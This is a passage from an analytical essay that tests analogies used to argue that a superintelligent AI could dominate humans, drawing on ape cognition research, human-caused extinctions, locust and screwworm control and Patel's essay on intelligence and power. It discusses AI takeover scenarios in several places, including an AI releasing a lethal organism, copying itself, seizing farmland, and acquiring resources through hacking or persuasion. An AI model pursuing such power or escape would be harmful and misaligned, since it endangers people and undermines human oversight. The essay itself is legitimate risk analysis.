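Conitzer assumes the gap, so the memoirs are not evidence that such an AI is possible, and he admits that real ants could never align humans. He considers the view that AI will surpass people but not by much, so that a person could still follow its reasoning with enough effort and help. He finds it hard to believe that humans, who appeared so recently, are already close to the maximum intelligence. He takes more seriously the possibility that language and culture let human understanding keep growing,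 but he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. He notes that physicists still have little intuitive grasp of quantum mechanics a century after developing it.

Conitzer also thinks a much smaller gap could be dangerous. An AI might understand the world less well than people do in some respects but be vastly better at engineering, or much faster. Such an AI might release an organism that kills everyone, by accident or on someone's orders, even if it could not keep itself running for more than a year afterwards.

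## What gave humans power over other animals

The second premise, Cause, is that humans have power over other animals because humans are more intelligent. It is a claim about the past, so fossils, old campsites and experiments with apes all provide evidence about it.

In a 2007 essay, *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky argues that intelligence gave humans their power over other animals. Five million years ago, he writes, animals fought one another with teeth, shells and venom, and no species was winning. Then came our ancestors, the "Squishy Things", who had no claws or armour. An observer at the time would have laughed at the idea that they might one day cut stone with steel or alter DNA, since their bodies could not make steel and their fingers were far too big to pick up a molecule. They learned to do both, and Yudkowsky credits their brains. He was answering people who hear "intelligence"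 and think of a chess grandmaster with poor social skills. When they say that intelligence is no match for a gun, he replies that it took intelligence to invent guns.

He is right that guns come from brains, but no single brain invented them. He also models intelligence on a whole human being, including charisma, which is closer to intelligence as success than to intelligence as cognitive skill. He doesn't ask why humans took so long to get from the savanna to the Moon. This leaves a simple story in which human brains grew to about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and dominance followed.

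### A sample of one

If greater intelligence generally brought dominance, we should see this between other species too. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the danger from AI seriously but calls the argument from chimpanzees "far from airtight". He points out that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled their fate. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* adds that leopards live alongside chimpanzees and kill them fairly often. Its author, who claims no expertise, knows of no pattern in which the smartest animal in an area controls the local ecosystem, and suspects that humans are qualitatively different from all other animals.

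A defender of Cause can accept this and say that intelligence brings little power until it passes a threshold, which only humans have passed. That fits the mice and the leopards. But by the same reasoning, a wide gap in intelligence would not be enough to give an AI power over humans. The AI would have to cross a second threshold, and the post's author considers it an open question whether one exists.

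### The timing objection

David Chapman, a former AI researcher, raises a more damaging objection in his book *Better without AI*, which a commenter on the same post quotes. He argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years. Technologies that made people much more powerful began to accumulate only a few thousand years ago, apparently through cultural evolution rather than a rise in innate intelligence. He thinks such a rise almost certainly did not cause the Industrial Revolution either.

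Large brains alone cannot explain humans' power over other animals, because people had them long before they had farming, towns or industry. The oldest fossils that researchers usually assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Farming began about 12,000 years ago, the first large towns appeared about 9,000 years ago, and writing is a little over 5,000 years old. Farming has therefore existed for only the last 4% of the species' history, and steam-powered industry for less than a tenth of 1%. Neanderthals also had brains as large as ours, and they died out about 40,000 years ago.

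Brains kept changing for a while. Skulls from Jebel Irhoud are longer and lower than modern ones, and Simon Neubauer and colleagues estimated in 2018 that the modern rounded shape emerged gradually, between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Thinking may therefore have improved late, but any such improvement came long before farming, which people began independently in the Near East, China, New Guinea and the Americas within several thousand years of each other. The same genetic improvement is unlikely to have occurred in all those places at nearly the same time. A better explanation for farming is the end of the last ice age, which gave farmers a warmer and steadier climate.

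Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, in *The cultural evolution of technology*, support Chapman on the early period. They write that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of creatures with limited cognition and no cultural learning. They attribute humans' advantage to gradual improvements that people passed on to one another, because culture can produce useful tools much faster than genes can.

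### Hunters and large mammals

Chapman's claim that early humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees is too strong. Chimpanzees hunt monkeys, whereas Neanderthals at Neumark-Nord in Germany butchered straight-tusked elephants weighing up to 13 tonnes about 125,000 years ago. In 2023, Sabine Gaudzinski-Windheuser and colleagues examined the bones of more than 70 of these elephants and concluded that the Neanderthals had hunted them.

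Later hunters may have wiped out whole species. Christopher Sandom and colleagues (2014) counted 177 species of large mammal that disappeared between 132,000 and 1,000 years ago. Africa lost only 18, while North America lost 43 and South America 62. American animals, unlike African ones, had not evolved alongside humans before they met skilled hunters. Sandom's group found that the losses closely followed the history of human settlement and were at most weakly linked to climate, mainly in Europe and Asia.

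Other researchers give climate a much larger role, especially in North America. More than thirty genera of large mammals vanished there at the end of the ice age, as people spread and temperatures swung. The archaeologists Donald Grayson and David Meltzer found secure evidence of people killing animals from only a handful of those genera. Mathew Stewart and colleagues (2021) used radiocarbon dates to estimate the numbers of humans and large animals through time, and found that the animals' decline followed falls in temperature rather than growth in the human population. Supporters of the hunting explanation reply that large animals breed slowly, so light hunting could wipe out a species and leave few butchered skeletons. They also ask why the same animals had survived earlier swings in climate. Anthony Barnosky and colleagues concluded in 2004 that human activity and climate change had acted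 together in the northern continents. The evidence that people caused extinctions is clearest on islands. Settlers reached New Zealand around 1300, when the climate was fairly stable, and the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, were extinct within about two centuries.

The fossil record also offers some evidence for the simple story. Søren Faurby and colleagues (2020) compared four million years of carnivore fossils from East Africa with the size of our ancestors' brains. Extinctions of large carnivores rose as brains grew, and did not correlate with rainfall or temperature. But they also correlated with changes in vegetation, so the researchers needed a separate analysis of living African carnivores to argue that vegetation was not the cause. Tools and cooperation probably improved over the same period, so the correlation cannot show that larger brains caused the extinctions.

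People with spears and fire, but no farms or writing, could therefore do great damage to other species. But damage is a poor measure of power if power means the ability to get what one wants. Probably no hunter wanted mammoths to die out, since their extinction left the next generation with less to eat.

### Explorers who starved

Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, has collected cases in which intelligent people without local knowledge died where other people lived well. *The Secret of Our Success* (Holmes, 2016), a magazine article about Henrich's work, describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set off in 1845 with two fully equipped ships to find the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped the ships in the Canadian Arctic, and the last of the men starved. The Inuit had lived comfortably in the area for generations, and their name for a nearby bay means "lots of fat". The expedition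 lost 129 officers and crew, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition*.

Henrich and McElreath (2003), in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution*, describe a smaller expedition. In 1860 Robert Burke and three companions left Cooper's Creek in central Australia to cross to the north coast and back, with five loaded camels, a horse and twelve weeks of food. They took eight weeks to reach the coastal swamps. On the way back they ran short of food and began to eat the pack animals, and one man, Gray, died. The local Yandruwandha people gave the survivors fish and cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The men then made their own nardoo flour, but apparently left out the steps that disable an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died even though they had been eating. The fourth man, King, went to live with the Yandruwandha and survived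 until a rescue party found him.

The Yandruwandha had knowledge that no individual could have worked out in a few hungry weeks, though no one supposes they were a more intelligent kind of human than Burke. Carlsmith, citing Henrich, remarks that a lone human with no education or help would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments.

Franklin's case is weaker evidence than Burke's, because the Inuit lived in small groups that moved with the game, and even they might have failed to feed a hundred men in one place. All of these stories also compare humans with other humans, so intelligence hardly varies. They show that culture matters a great deal when intelligence is equal, but not that intelligence matters little.

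### Apes and toddlers

Researchers have to compare species to find out what intelligence contributes. In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007) gave the same 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 German children aged two and a half. The children could talk but were years away from reading or school. Ten of the tasks were physical, such as keeping track of a reward as the experimenter moved its container, and six were social, such as copying a solution or working out what someone was trying to do.

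If humans simply have more general intelligence, the children should have led by about the same amount throughout. They didn't.

| Share of trials correct | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Using a stick to reach a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |

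Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans have evolved special skills for learning from others, and that children use these to acquire everything else their culture has to teach. They acknowledged that humans might instead specialise in reasoning about unseen causes, including other people's thoughts. This would explain why children also beat the apes on three physical tasks that required them to infer a hidden cause, such as which of two shaken cups held the reward.

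*The mismeasure of ape social cognition* (Leavens, Bard and Hopkins, 2017) argues that the 2007 study and others like it cannot support conclusions about evolution. The experimenters tested apes through mesh or plastic barriers, while the children had a parent in the room. The children had also spent their whole lives among people who pointed at things and showed them what to do. In an earlier study of pointing, the only two apes raised in a human cultural setting did about as well as the children. Barriers alone probably don't explain the 2007 result, since the chimpanzees did well on physical tasks behind the same barriers. Upbringing is a more serious problem, because it would help most with the tasks on which the children led.

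The equal scores on physical tasks also compare toddlers with chimpanzees that were ten years old on average. Ten-year-old children would have been far ahead. Herrmann's group would attribute that later lead to culture, while someone who credits bigger brains would attribute much of it to growth, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Brain size alone does look like a poor guide to performance on these tasks. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* (2020) reports that ravens, whose brains weigh about 15 grams, performed similarly to great apes on a version of them.

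Learning from others is a cognitive skill. If it is what separates us from chimpanzees, human power does come from a difference between minds, but a much more specific one than in the simple story.

### Language, hands, fire and numbers

Language is the most popular alternative to general intelligence as an explanation for human power over other animals. The forum post *Why should we assume that vastly increased intelligence results in vastly increased power?* suggests that people needed only enough intelligence to develop complex language, which let billions of them combine what they learned by trial and error. On this view, humans have power over chimpanzees because of guns and metal cages, which nobody devised by pure thought. The post speculates that a chimpanzee could manage every step towards making a gun if chimpanzees could pass the steps on. That is hard to believe of metallurgy,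 but the weaker claim that each step was small is reasonable.

Hands must also have mattered. Killer whales have brains several times heavier than ours and teach hunting methods to their young, but an animal with flippers cannot make a spear or light a fire, especially under water. Chimpanzees have hands but never developed metallurgy, so hands cannot be enough. The primatologist Richard Wrangham argues that cooking gave our ancestors more energy from the same food, which allowed them to evolve larger brains. If he is right, a technology helped make humans more intelligent.

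The number of people who exchange ideas seems to matter too. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) counted the kinds of fishing tool in ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Ten islands are a small sample, and studies of hunter-gatherers have found that the environment predicts their tools better than population does. But groups can lose technology. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit of north-west Greenland, and the survivors no longer knew how to make kayaks or bows. They went without for about forty years, until Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and taught them.

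All these causes depend on a brain that can use them. In the late 1940s the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes began raising a chimpanzee, Viki, in their home as if she were a child, and after years of training she could say about four words. Her vocal tract was part of the problem, and apes that use symbols have since learned far more, but no ape has learned to read a manual or improve a tool design as an ordinary child eventually can. So the difference between brains matters a great deal when culture is roughly equal, just as culture mattered between Burke and the Yandruwandha, whose brains were equal.

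Intelligence and social learning may also have evolved together. *Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. In similar zoo conditions, the Sumatrans were better at solving problems. This would be expected if animals with more chances to learn from others evolve greater general intelligence, though a comparison of two species can only be suggestive.

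### Whether an AI could repeat the step

Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, concludes from this history that the comparison with chimpanzees is misleading. Humans went from no symbolic language to a highly developed one, and from no accumulated technology to a great deal of it. He calls these zero-to-one steps and thinks they cannot be repeated. Because we already have physics, for example, an AI could only improve on it. He also thinks that going from no understanding of evolution to modern biology was a bigger leap than any later refinement of biology is likely to be.

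His "zero" is a slight exaggeration. Chimpanzees pass on some habits, and *Brokering peace in the ape (culture) wars*, a 2026 review, describes the primatologist Christophe Boesch's complaint that researchers demand proof of imitation or teaching from apes but take both for granted in humans. Still, nobody has found a chimpanzee tradition that has grown over many generations into anything like a bow. A harder problem for Vinding is that a step may not have to start from zero to be decisive. Spain and the Aztec Empire both had language and accumulated technology in 1519, but the difference in what they had accumulated still mattered, as did smallpox and the Spaniards' local allies.

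People who expect AI to gain a similar advantage can reply to the argument from culture that an AI would not have to wait 300,000 years, because it learns from human writing and so starts with much of the knowledge humans have accumulated. Commenters on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* note that language models already train on far more text than anyone could read. One doubts how much this reveals about the models' own intelligence, since a language model built in 1950, with no internet to learn from, might not have been able to do very much. That doubt matters less to someone who fears what the system can do today, with the internet available.

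But people have the same stock of knowledge. Humans had accumulated knowledge when chimpanzees had almost none, whereas an AI's makers would have the same libraries as the AI, as well as skills that nobody wrote down. Burke might have died even with a book about nardoo if its author had not thought the washing and grinding worth mentioning. An AI's advantage would have to come from using the shared knowledge better or adding to it faster.

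The other reply is that an AI could do both. Carlsmith notes that people could duplicate artificial systems, and transfer information between them, much more easily than they could with brains. A commenter on the forum post writes that a human expert takes 20 to 30 years to train and then grows old, while an AI might copy itself, with everything it has learned, in seconds or minutes. The commenter adds that an AI could also be expert in every field at once, so noticing that a result in one field is useful in another need not take years.

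Sceptics in the same discussion answer that a species either accumulates knowledge or doesn't, and that humans already do, so the only remaining difference is speed. As in the reply to Deutsch, speed could be enough. One commenter imagines being awake for only one day a month, which would make everyone else only about thirty times faster, and expects to be overwhelmed after a few such days. He concedes that the analogy requires a world full of fast AIs.

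On the argument from culture, AI therefore resembles a new population more than a clever chimpanzee's descendant. Software could have most of what Henrich thinks gave humans their power, including language, large numbers and reliable copying, though it would start without hands. Large numbers may help only modestly, since Pacific islands with ten times the population had only about twice as many kinds of tool. Copies of one AI might also make the same mistakes and add less variety than the same number of people.

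### What is left of the premise

The claim that intelligence gave humans power over other animals is false if it means that the more intelligent of two species always, or even usually, controls the other. Mice and leopards are counterexamples. The claim is also false if it means that a larger brain was enough, because humans had large brains for most of their history without anything like their present power.

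A narrower version fits the evidence much better. Human minds differ from those of other apes in ways that let people learn from one another and keep what they learn. Over tens of thousands of years, together with hands, fire and growing numbers, this gave people power that no other animal has. Intelligence is a necessary part of that explanation, but the evidence does not show how much power a further increase in intelligence would bring once a species has culture, and Transfer depends on that. The evidence gives more reason to worry about many AI systems that build on one another's discoveries than about a single brilliant machine with no one to learn from.

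## What humans have done to grasshoppers and bumblebees

The history of the last 150 years only partly supports the assumption behind the insect comparisons, that people can do as they like with insects. American settlers tried to destroy one species of grasshopper and failed, then probably wiped it out by accident. Governments have fought another species for decades and are still spraying it.

### The Rocky Mountain locust

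Locusts are grasshoppers that change their behaviour and swarm when crowded. In the summer of 1875, Rocky Mountain locusts flew over Plattsmouth, Nebraska, for five days. A. L. Child of the US Signal Corps timed the insects overhead, telegraphed neighbouring towns, and estimated that the swarm was 1,800 miles long and at least 110 miles wide. Jeffrey Lockwood, an entomologist at the University of Wyoming, describes the swarm in High Country News (2003).

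Nobody knows how many insects there were. Lockwood's article suggests about 10 billion, but over the area Child gave, that would be one locust for every 50 square metres, which could hardly have darkened the sun. Another estimate, usually credited to the book Lockwood published a year later, is 3.5 trillion. Child's area may be too large, because a length of 1,800 miles implies that the locusts flew at 15 miles an hour, day and night, for five days. According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) about locusts*, swarms of the related desert locust fly by day.

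The swarms were a disaster for farmers. Troops handed out food and blankets, and many families abandoned their land. Settlers fought the insects with floods, fire and dynamite, to almost no effect. The federal government appointed three entomologists to study the problem. One of them, Riley, asked in *The Rocky Mountain Locust* (1880) how best to destroy the insect in its permanent breeding grounds.

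Wetter weather had already reduced the invasions by then. Entomologists expected the locusts to return with the next drought, but they never did. The last specimens collected alive came from the Canadian prairie in 1902.

Lockwood argues that the locust died out because it depended on a very small part of its range. Between outbreaks, the survivors retreated to river valleys in Wyoming and Montana, where settlers had found the best farmland. The settlers irrigated the valleys, grazed cattle there and removed the beavers. They also ploughed, and grasshopper eggs fail to hatch in disturbed soil. A few farmers with horses could therefore wipe out the locust in these valleys, although an army could not have done so across the Great Plains.

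In *Locust*, a review of Lockwood's book, Hopkins (2005) describes rival theories about the disappearance of the Rocky Mountain locust. Some researchers thought that the locust needed the bison herds, or that alfalfa, a new crop that stunts young grasshoppers, had poisoned its food supply. Others suspected that it never died out and was only the swarming form of a common grasshopper. Hopkins considers most of these theories refuted. *A DNA investigation into the mysterious disappearance of the Rocky Mountain grasshopper* (2004) also rules out inbreeding as a cause, because specimens from museums and a glacier had plenty of genetic variation.

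The glacier's layers also contain locusts from outbreaks long before European settlement, which showed Lockwood that the population had often crashed and recovered. He therefore had to explain why it didn't recover in the 1880s. Farming in the valleys fits both the place and the date, but the evidence is circumstantial, since nobody recorded the last locusts dying there.

The settlers caused this extinction by accident, but they didn't regret it. Riley had wanted to attack the locust in its breeding grounds, and the farmers who ploughed up those grounds achieved his aim without knowing it. Lockwood doubts that people would have spared the last few locusts even if they had found them.

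### The desert locust

The desert locust lives in Africa, the Middle East and South Asia. People have had only partial success in controlling it, despite having far better weapons than dynamite. A square kilometre of swarm contains at least 40 million adults, which eat as much in a day as about 35,000 people. Each generation can be up to 20 times larger than the one before, so the population can grow 8,000-fold in nine months, according to FAO.

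In 2018 two cyclones soaked the Arabian Peninsula, creating ideal conditions for desert locusts to breed. Several generations hatched before anyone noticed. *Regional Differences in Control Operations during the 2019–2021 Desert Locust Upsurge* (Retkute, Hinton and colleagues, 2021) reports that swarms had appeared in more than 22 countries by June 2020. FAO estimated that one swarm in Kenya covered 2,400 square kilometres and could have contained 200 billion locusts, according to Oman Observer's *Factfile*.

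Retkute and colleagues counted more than 39,000 locust control operations between January 2019 and June 2021. Two thirds used vehicle-mounted sprayers, and fewer than a tenth used aircraft. *Insecticide Use against Desert Locust in the Horn of Africa 2019–2021* (2023) reports that the invasion overwhelmed the control services in Ethiopia, Kenya and Somalia. Ethiopia and Kenya began with insecticides they had stocked for other pests, but most of these chemicals were too toxic or did not work well on locusts.

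The campaign eventually succeeded. FAO's *Desert locust crisis (2020–2021)* reports that donors gave $230.5 million, which paid to treat nearly 2.3 million hectares in the Horn of Africa and Yemen. FAO estimates that this saved crops and milk worth $1.77 billion and secured food for 41.5 million people. But FAO ran the campaign, and estimates of averted losses are hard to check. Drier weather also helped. Actual losses may have been larger than those averted, since TMG Think Tank's *From Crisis to Innovation* cites a World Bank estimate of up to $8.5 billion in damage for 2020 alone.

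Spraying also harmed insects that nobody was trying to kill. An overdose of one insecticide in Kenya killed birds and honeybees. Honey production in Ethiopia was 78% lower in 2020 than before the upsurge. The fall coincided with the spraying, but the spraying may not have caused it, because the locusts had also been eating the plants that bees feed on.

Another outbreak has followed in the west. In November 2025, control teams treated 30,860 hectares against locusts in north-west Africa, according to FAO's *A serious outbreak continues in the West* (2025). The area treated per month reached 88,501 hectares in June 2026, when groups of adults were spreading through Morocco, then fell to 100 hectares in August and zero in September. The 6 November brief in FAO's *Latest updates of the locust situation* (2026) reports new groups in Mauritania and warns that outbreaks could develop there.

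In quiet periods the Rocky Mountain locust lived in a few valleys, whereas the desert locust lives across 16 million square kilometres in about thirty countries, an area too large to plough. FAO lists nine reasons why control is difficult, including land mines, bad roads, poor relations between governments, and the difficulty of keeping trained staff through years without locusts, but the list doesn't include the intelligence of desert locusts or humans.

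### Bumblebees

People have nothing against bumblebees, and some farmers depend on them, but the populations of several species have collapsed anyway. The rusty patched bumblebee once lived in 28 American states and two Canadian provinces. When the US Fish and Wildlife Service listed it as endangered in 2017, the agency estimated that it had declined by about 87% over two decades. Franklin's bumblebee lived only in a small area of southern Oregon and northern California. The entomologist Robbin Thorp counted 94 in 1998 and saw one worker in 2006. Nobody has confirmed a sighting since, but the agency listed the species as endangered in 2021 in case some survive.

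The agency doesn't blame one cause for either decline, but the evidence for some causes is better than for others.

Disease is the best-supported explanation for the decline of some American bumblebees. In the early 1990s companies sent American queens to Europe for rearing and brought their colonies back. Thorp suspected that they had picked up a foreign strain of *Nosema bombi*, a gut parasite. Sydney Cameron and colleagues (2011) surveyed eight American species and found that the declining ones had more *Nosema* and less genetic diversity. In 2016 Cameron's group tested museum specimens and found that infections had risen in the mid-to-late 1990s, when the parasite was also ruining commercial colonies. They found no sign of a foreign strain, so commercial rearing may have spread a parasite that was already in America.

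Most of the evidence for pesticides as a cause of the decline comes from other bumblebee species. In a Swedish field experiment, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues (2015) found that colonies beside oilseed rape sown with insecticide-coated seeds grew less and produced fewer queens. But such coatings became common on American maize and soya only after about 2003, when both American species were already in steep decline.

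Habitat loss explains less than one might expect, because farmers had ploughed up most of the American prairie long before the 1990s and the mountain meadows where Franklin's bumblebee lived are still largely intact. Habitat loss does make recovery harder for the rusty patched bumblebee. Climate change is the least certain of the four causes for these two species, although Peter Soroye and colleagues (2020) linked hotter conditions to bumblebee losses across North America and Europe.

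People began breeding other bumblebees to pollinate crops. Tomato flowers release their pollen when shaken, and a bumblebee shakes them by gripping the flower and vibrating its flight muscles, which honeybees don't do. Greenhouse growers used to shake the flowers by hand with electric vibrators, until the Belgian vet Roland De Jonghe found in 1985 that bumblebees did the job better. He founded a company to breed them. By 2004 producers were selling about a million colonies a year, mostly for tomatoes, according to a history of the industry by Hayo Velthuis and Adriaan van Doorn.

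The trade has harmed wild bees in at least one other place. Chile began importing European bumblebees in the late 1990s. They escaped, crossed into Argentina and spread through Patagonia. As they arrived, the giant native bumblebee vanished from much of its range.

Humans depend on pollinators, but it is easy to overstate how much. Alexandra-Maria Klein and colleagues (2007) found that 87 of 115 leading food crops benefit from animal pollination. Those crops supply about 35% of the world's food by weight, but most would still yield something without pollinators. In 2016 IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, attributed only 5% to 8% of crop production directly to pollinators. Wheat, rice and maize don't need animal pollination. Losing all pollinators would worsen diets and raise prices, but it would not cause universal famine.

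This dependence gives people a reason to keep some bumblebees, but it did little for the rusty patched bumblebee, because tomato growers can buy a different species by the box.

### The screwworm

The locust and bumblebee cases may be weak evidence of what people can do to an insect, because nobody made a sustained attempt to exterminate the species in either case. The campaign against the New World screwworm is a fairer test. The screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in open wounds, and its maggots eat living flesh and can kill an untreated cow.

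In the 1930s Edward Knipling, an entomologist at the US Department of Agriculture, thought of using the fly's own mating habits against it. A female usually mates only once. If her mate is sterile, her eggs don't hatch, and she has lost her chance to breed. A factory could rear flies by the million, sterilise them with radiation and drop them from aircraft. Suppose there are $N$ wild females and as many wild males, $S$ sterile males that compete equally well for mates, and a population that would otherwise multiply by $R$ in each generation. The next generation then has

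$$N' = R\,N \times \frac{N}{N+S}$$

wild females. The fraction is the share of females that find a fertile mate. The population shrinks if $S$ is greater than $(R-1)N$, so a fly that would otherwise increase fivefold needs more than four sterile males for every wild one. Knipling published calculations like these in 1955:

| Generation | No natural growth, 2 million sterile males | Fivefold growth, 2 million sterile males | Fivefold growth, 9 million sterile males |
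|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 333,333 | 1,666,667 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 47,619 | 3,787,879 | 131,579 |
| 3 | 1,107 | about 12.4 million | 9,480 |
| 4 | fewer than 1 | about 53 million | 50 |

If the releases are large enough, each one works better than the last, because the same number of sterile males competes with fewer wild ones. Insecticide becomes less effective as the population shrinks, because the last few insects are the hardest to find. But if the releases are too small, the wild population outgrows them and the money is largely wasted.

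The method cleared Curaçao in 1954 and Florida by the end of that decade. Texas Public Radio's *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (2026) dates eradication from the United States to the 1960s, though flies kept arriving from Mexico, and in 1972 there were still around 95,000 cases. The programme then moved south through Mexico and Central America. By 2006 it had reached Panama, where weekly releases maintained a barrier against flies from South America.

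The screwworm fly began spreading beyond the barrier in 2023, reached southern Mexico in November 2024 and was found in a Texas calf on 3 June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *New World Screwworm* (2026). KEDT's *New World screwworm cases rise to 130* (2026) reports 130 cases in American animals by 12 November, up from 79 at the start of the month.

Officials seemed to be winning during the summer, with only four new infestations in August and three in September. Sonja Swiger, an entomologist at Texas A&M, thinks the weather was simply too hot and dry for the fly. More than 90 infestations followed in November, and the fly has now spread through Texas, New Mexico and Arizona almost to California.

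Knipling's formula explains why this is hard to reverse. Factories in Panama and Mexico together produce about 200 million sterile flies a week, whereas USDA, the agriculture department, was producing about 500 million a week when it drove the fly out of much of the country. Spreading too few flies over a growing area can push the ratio below the threshold everywhere. When USDA moved releases towards Arizona and New Mexico, more cases appeared in South Texas. A new factory in Texas should open in April 2027 and is planned to produce up to 300 million flies a week. Texas Public Radio puts its cost at about $600 million. Sandra Leyendecker, a vet with the Texas Animal Health Commission, hopes for an adequate supply by late 2027.

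The screwworm campaign is probably the closest real case to Kesteloot's cats and laser pointer. A female fly cannot tell that a male is sterile, so she mates with him and lays eggs that don't hatch. The campaign took years of laboratory work and trials on islands, and then factories that had to keep running, so no one could have done it by thinking alone.

### One person and one field

One person clearing a one-hectare field, somewhat larger than a football pitch, with bare hands would have to remove about 120,000 grasshoppers if there were ten on every square yard. *Control of Pest Grasshoppers in North America* (Dakhel, Jaronski and Schell, 2020) reports that American land managers have used that density as the threshold for considering action for more than fifty years.

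Someone who caught one grasshopper every ten seconds for ten hours a day would need 33 days to catch all 120,000, if no more arrived from neighboring land and the last ones were as easy to catch as the first. Neither is likely. Even if the person caught 95% of them, which would be very hard, the remaining 6,000 could restore the original number in one generation by multiplying twentyfold, FAO's upper figure for the desert locust. Most grasshoppers increase more slowly, but they would have all of the next summer to recover.

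A more intelligent person would do a little better. They might realise that next year's grasshoppers are already in the ground as eggs, and decide to dig them up. But the top five centimetres of soil on a hectare weigh around 650 tonnes. The person is limited by how much work they can do by hand, and a better plan doesn't help enough.

With a telephone, a bank account and an industrial economy, the same person could hire a contractor to spray the field from a small plane with diflubenzuron, a chemical that prevents young grasshoppers from forming a new outer skeleton when they moult. It stays active for about four weeks, so the pilot can leave strips of the field unsprayed and let the insects wander into the treated ones. A large campaign in Wyoming in 2010 cost an average of $1.25 per protected hectare. The person could also hire a tractor to plough up the eggs, or build houses on the field.

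Insecticides don't kill every grasshopper, so farmers settle for killing enough of them to save the grass. Carbaryl, an older insecticide, kills between 30% and 80% of them in the first two days, and perhaps 90% in ideal conditions.

The person in the second case has the same brain as in the first, but different equipment and help from people who know how to use it. The example is evidence that an individual's intelligence is a poor guide to what that individual can do. It is not evidence that intelligence is unimportant, because many brains produced the aircraft and the chemical, as they did the guns in Yudkowsky's essay. A defender of the comparisons can reply that a superintelligence should be compared to the whole economy, not to the person in the field. This roughly fits Yudkowsky's definition of a superintelligence as a mind that outperforms all of human civilisation, but his definition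 concerns thinking, not physical equipment such as the plane.

### Carrying the record over to AI

The extinct Rocky Mountain locust supports the fear of accidental extinction better than the ant heap under the skyscraper does, because ants as a group are doing well. But farming destroyed the locust only because the whole species periodically withdrew to a few valleys, whereas people are spread across continents. Lockwood wonders whether humans have a bottleneck too, since most of our food comes from wheat, rice and maize. An AI project that took over much of the world's farmland could be deadly without any hostility. Unlike the locusts, which could not connect ploughing with the loss of their young, people would notice the loss of their farmland and would have a chance to resist if it happened slowly enough.

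The failures of pest control offer little reassurance about superintelligence. Many of FAO's difficulties come from people, because governments quarrel and budgets shrink when the swarms go away. A single AI with one set of aims might have none of these problems, though many AI systems with different owners might have plenty. People have also rarely wanted insects gone as badly as the argument for extinction requires. For example, nobody pays to kill desert locusts in an empty desert, where they do no harm.

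Insects' numbers and breeding rate protect them far better than ours would protect us. The desert locust can multiply 8,000-fold in nine months. The human population, at its fastest in the 1960s, grew by just over 2% a year and needed more than thirty years to double. In this respect we are more like the moa than the locust. An AI could multiply quickly if it can copy itself, although every copy needs a computer to run on and someone has to build the computers.

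An AI that relied on people to run power stations would have a reason to keep some of us, as tomato growers keep bumblebees, but that might not help everyone else. However, bumblebees' usefulness never gave them any say in what growers did because, unlike human workers, they can't understand that they are needed or refuse to work.

The lesson about equipment is the hardest to apply to AI. Everything that gave a person power over the insects in a field already belonged to humans. An AI would start with no resources of its own, which the chess comparison leaves out, and would have to get the equivalent of a spray plane from the humans it was supposed to overpower. People never had to get their equipment from grasshoppers, so the history of pest control cannot show whether an AI could get what it needed from us.

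## Whether intelligence brings authority over people

An AI that starts with no resources would have to get them from people. It might steal some by hacking, but for the rest it would need people to trade with it, work for it, believe it or obey it. Transfer, the premise that greater intelligence would give an AI power over people and the physical world, therefore depends partly on authority. People have authority when others do what they want because those others accept their right to decide.

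### Patel's argument

Patel (2026) argues in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* that intelligence by itself does not bring much authority. Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Deutsch, published the essay on 16 May 2026. He opens with a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals across a wide range of domains. The other person replied that Donald Trump must then be the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel adds that, by that definition, Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He accepts that such men are competent and clever, but says that people who imagine a superintelligence are not imagining a more extreme version of Trump.

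If intelligence is instead defined as abstract skill, such as manipulating concepts and rotating shapes, then the most powerful people are not the most intelligent. Patel remarks that "the physicists are not running the world", and suspects that extreme power correlates even less with abstract skill than with height.

He thinks power comes mostly from having the authority and trust to make large numbers of people collaborate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the American government as legitimate, and it gives its president a great deal of authority. He thinks games such as Go and Diplomacy mislead people about this because their designers isolated strategic reasoning and rewarded it.

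Patel allows that AI could seek power, and he says a digital mind could have whatever skills and drives Trump has. But he argues that companies are making AI smarter by training it on economically valuable tasks like coding, and that skill at those tasks has little to do with power. He expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in the ordinary capitalist way, rather than a single AI to outthink everyone.

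Stalin's career only partly fits the argument. He became general secretary of the Communist Party in 1922, and the post let him appoint officials all over the country, who then owed him their jobs. His authority came from the office, as Patel would expect, but it took judgement to see how useful the office was before his rivals did.

Patel's two definitions also leave out social skill. Guessing what someone wants, choosing whom to trust and finding the right words are mental skills, and Bostrom's definition of superintelligence includes them. A machine that met his definition would be better at politics than any politician, as well as better at physics than any physicist. Patel's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that a brilliant programmer or scientist in a box would soon be in charge. It is much weaker against Bostrom's machine, though even a brilliant politician needs an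 office or a following to gain power.

### Individual and national IQ

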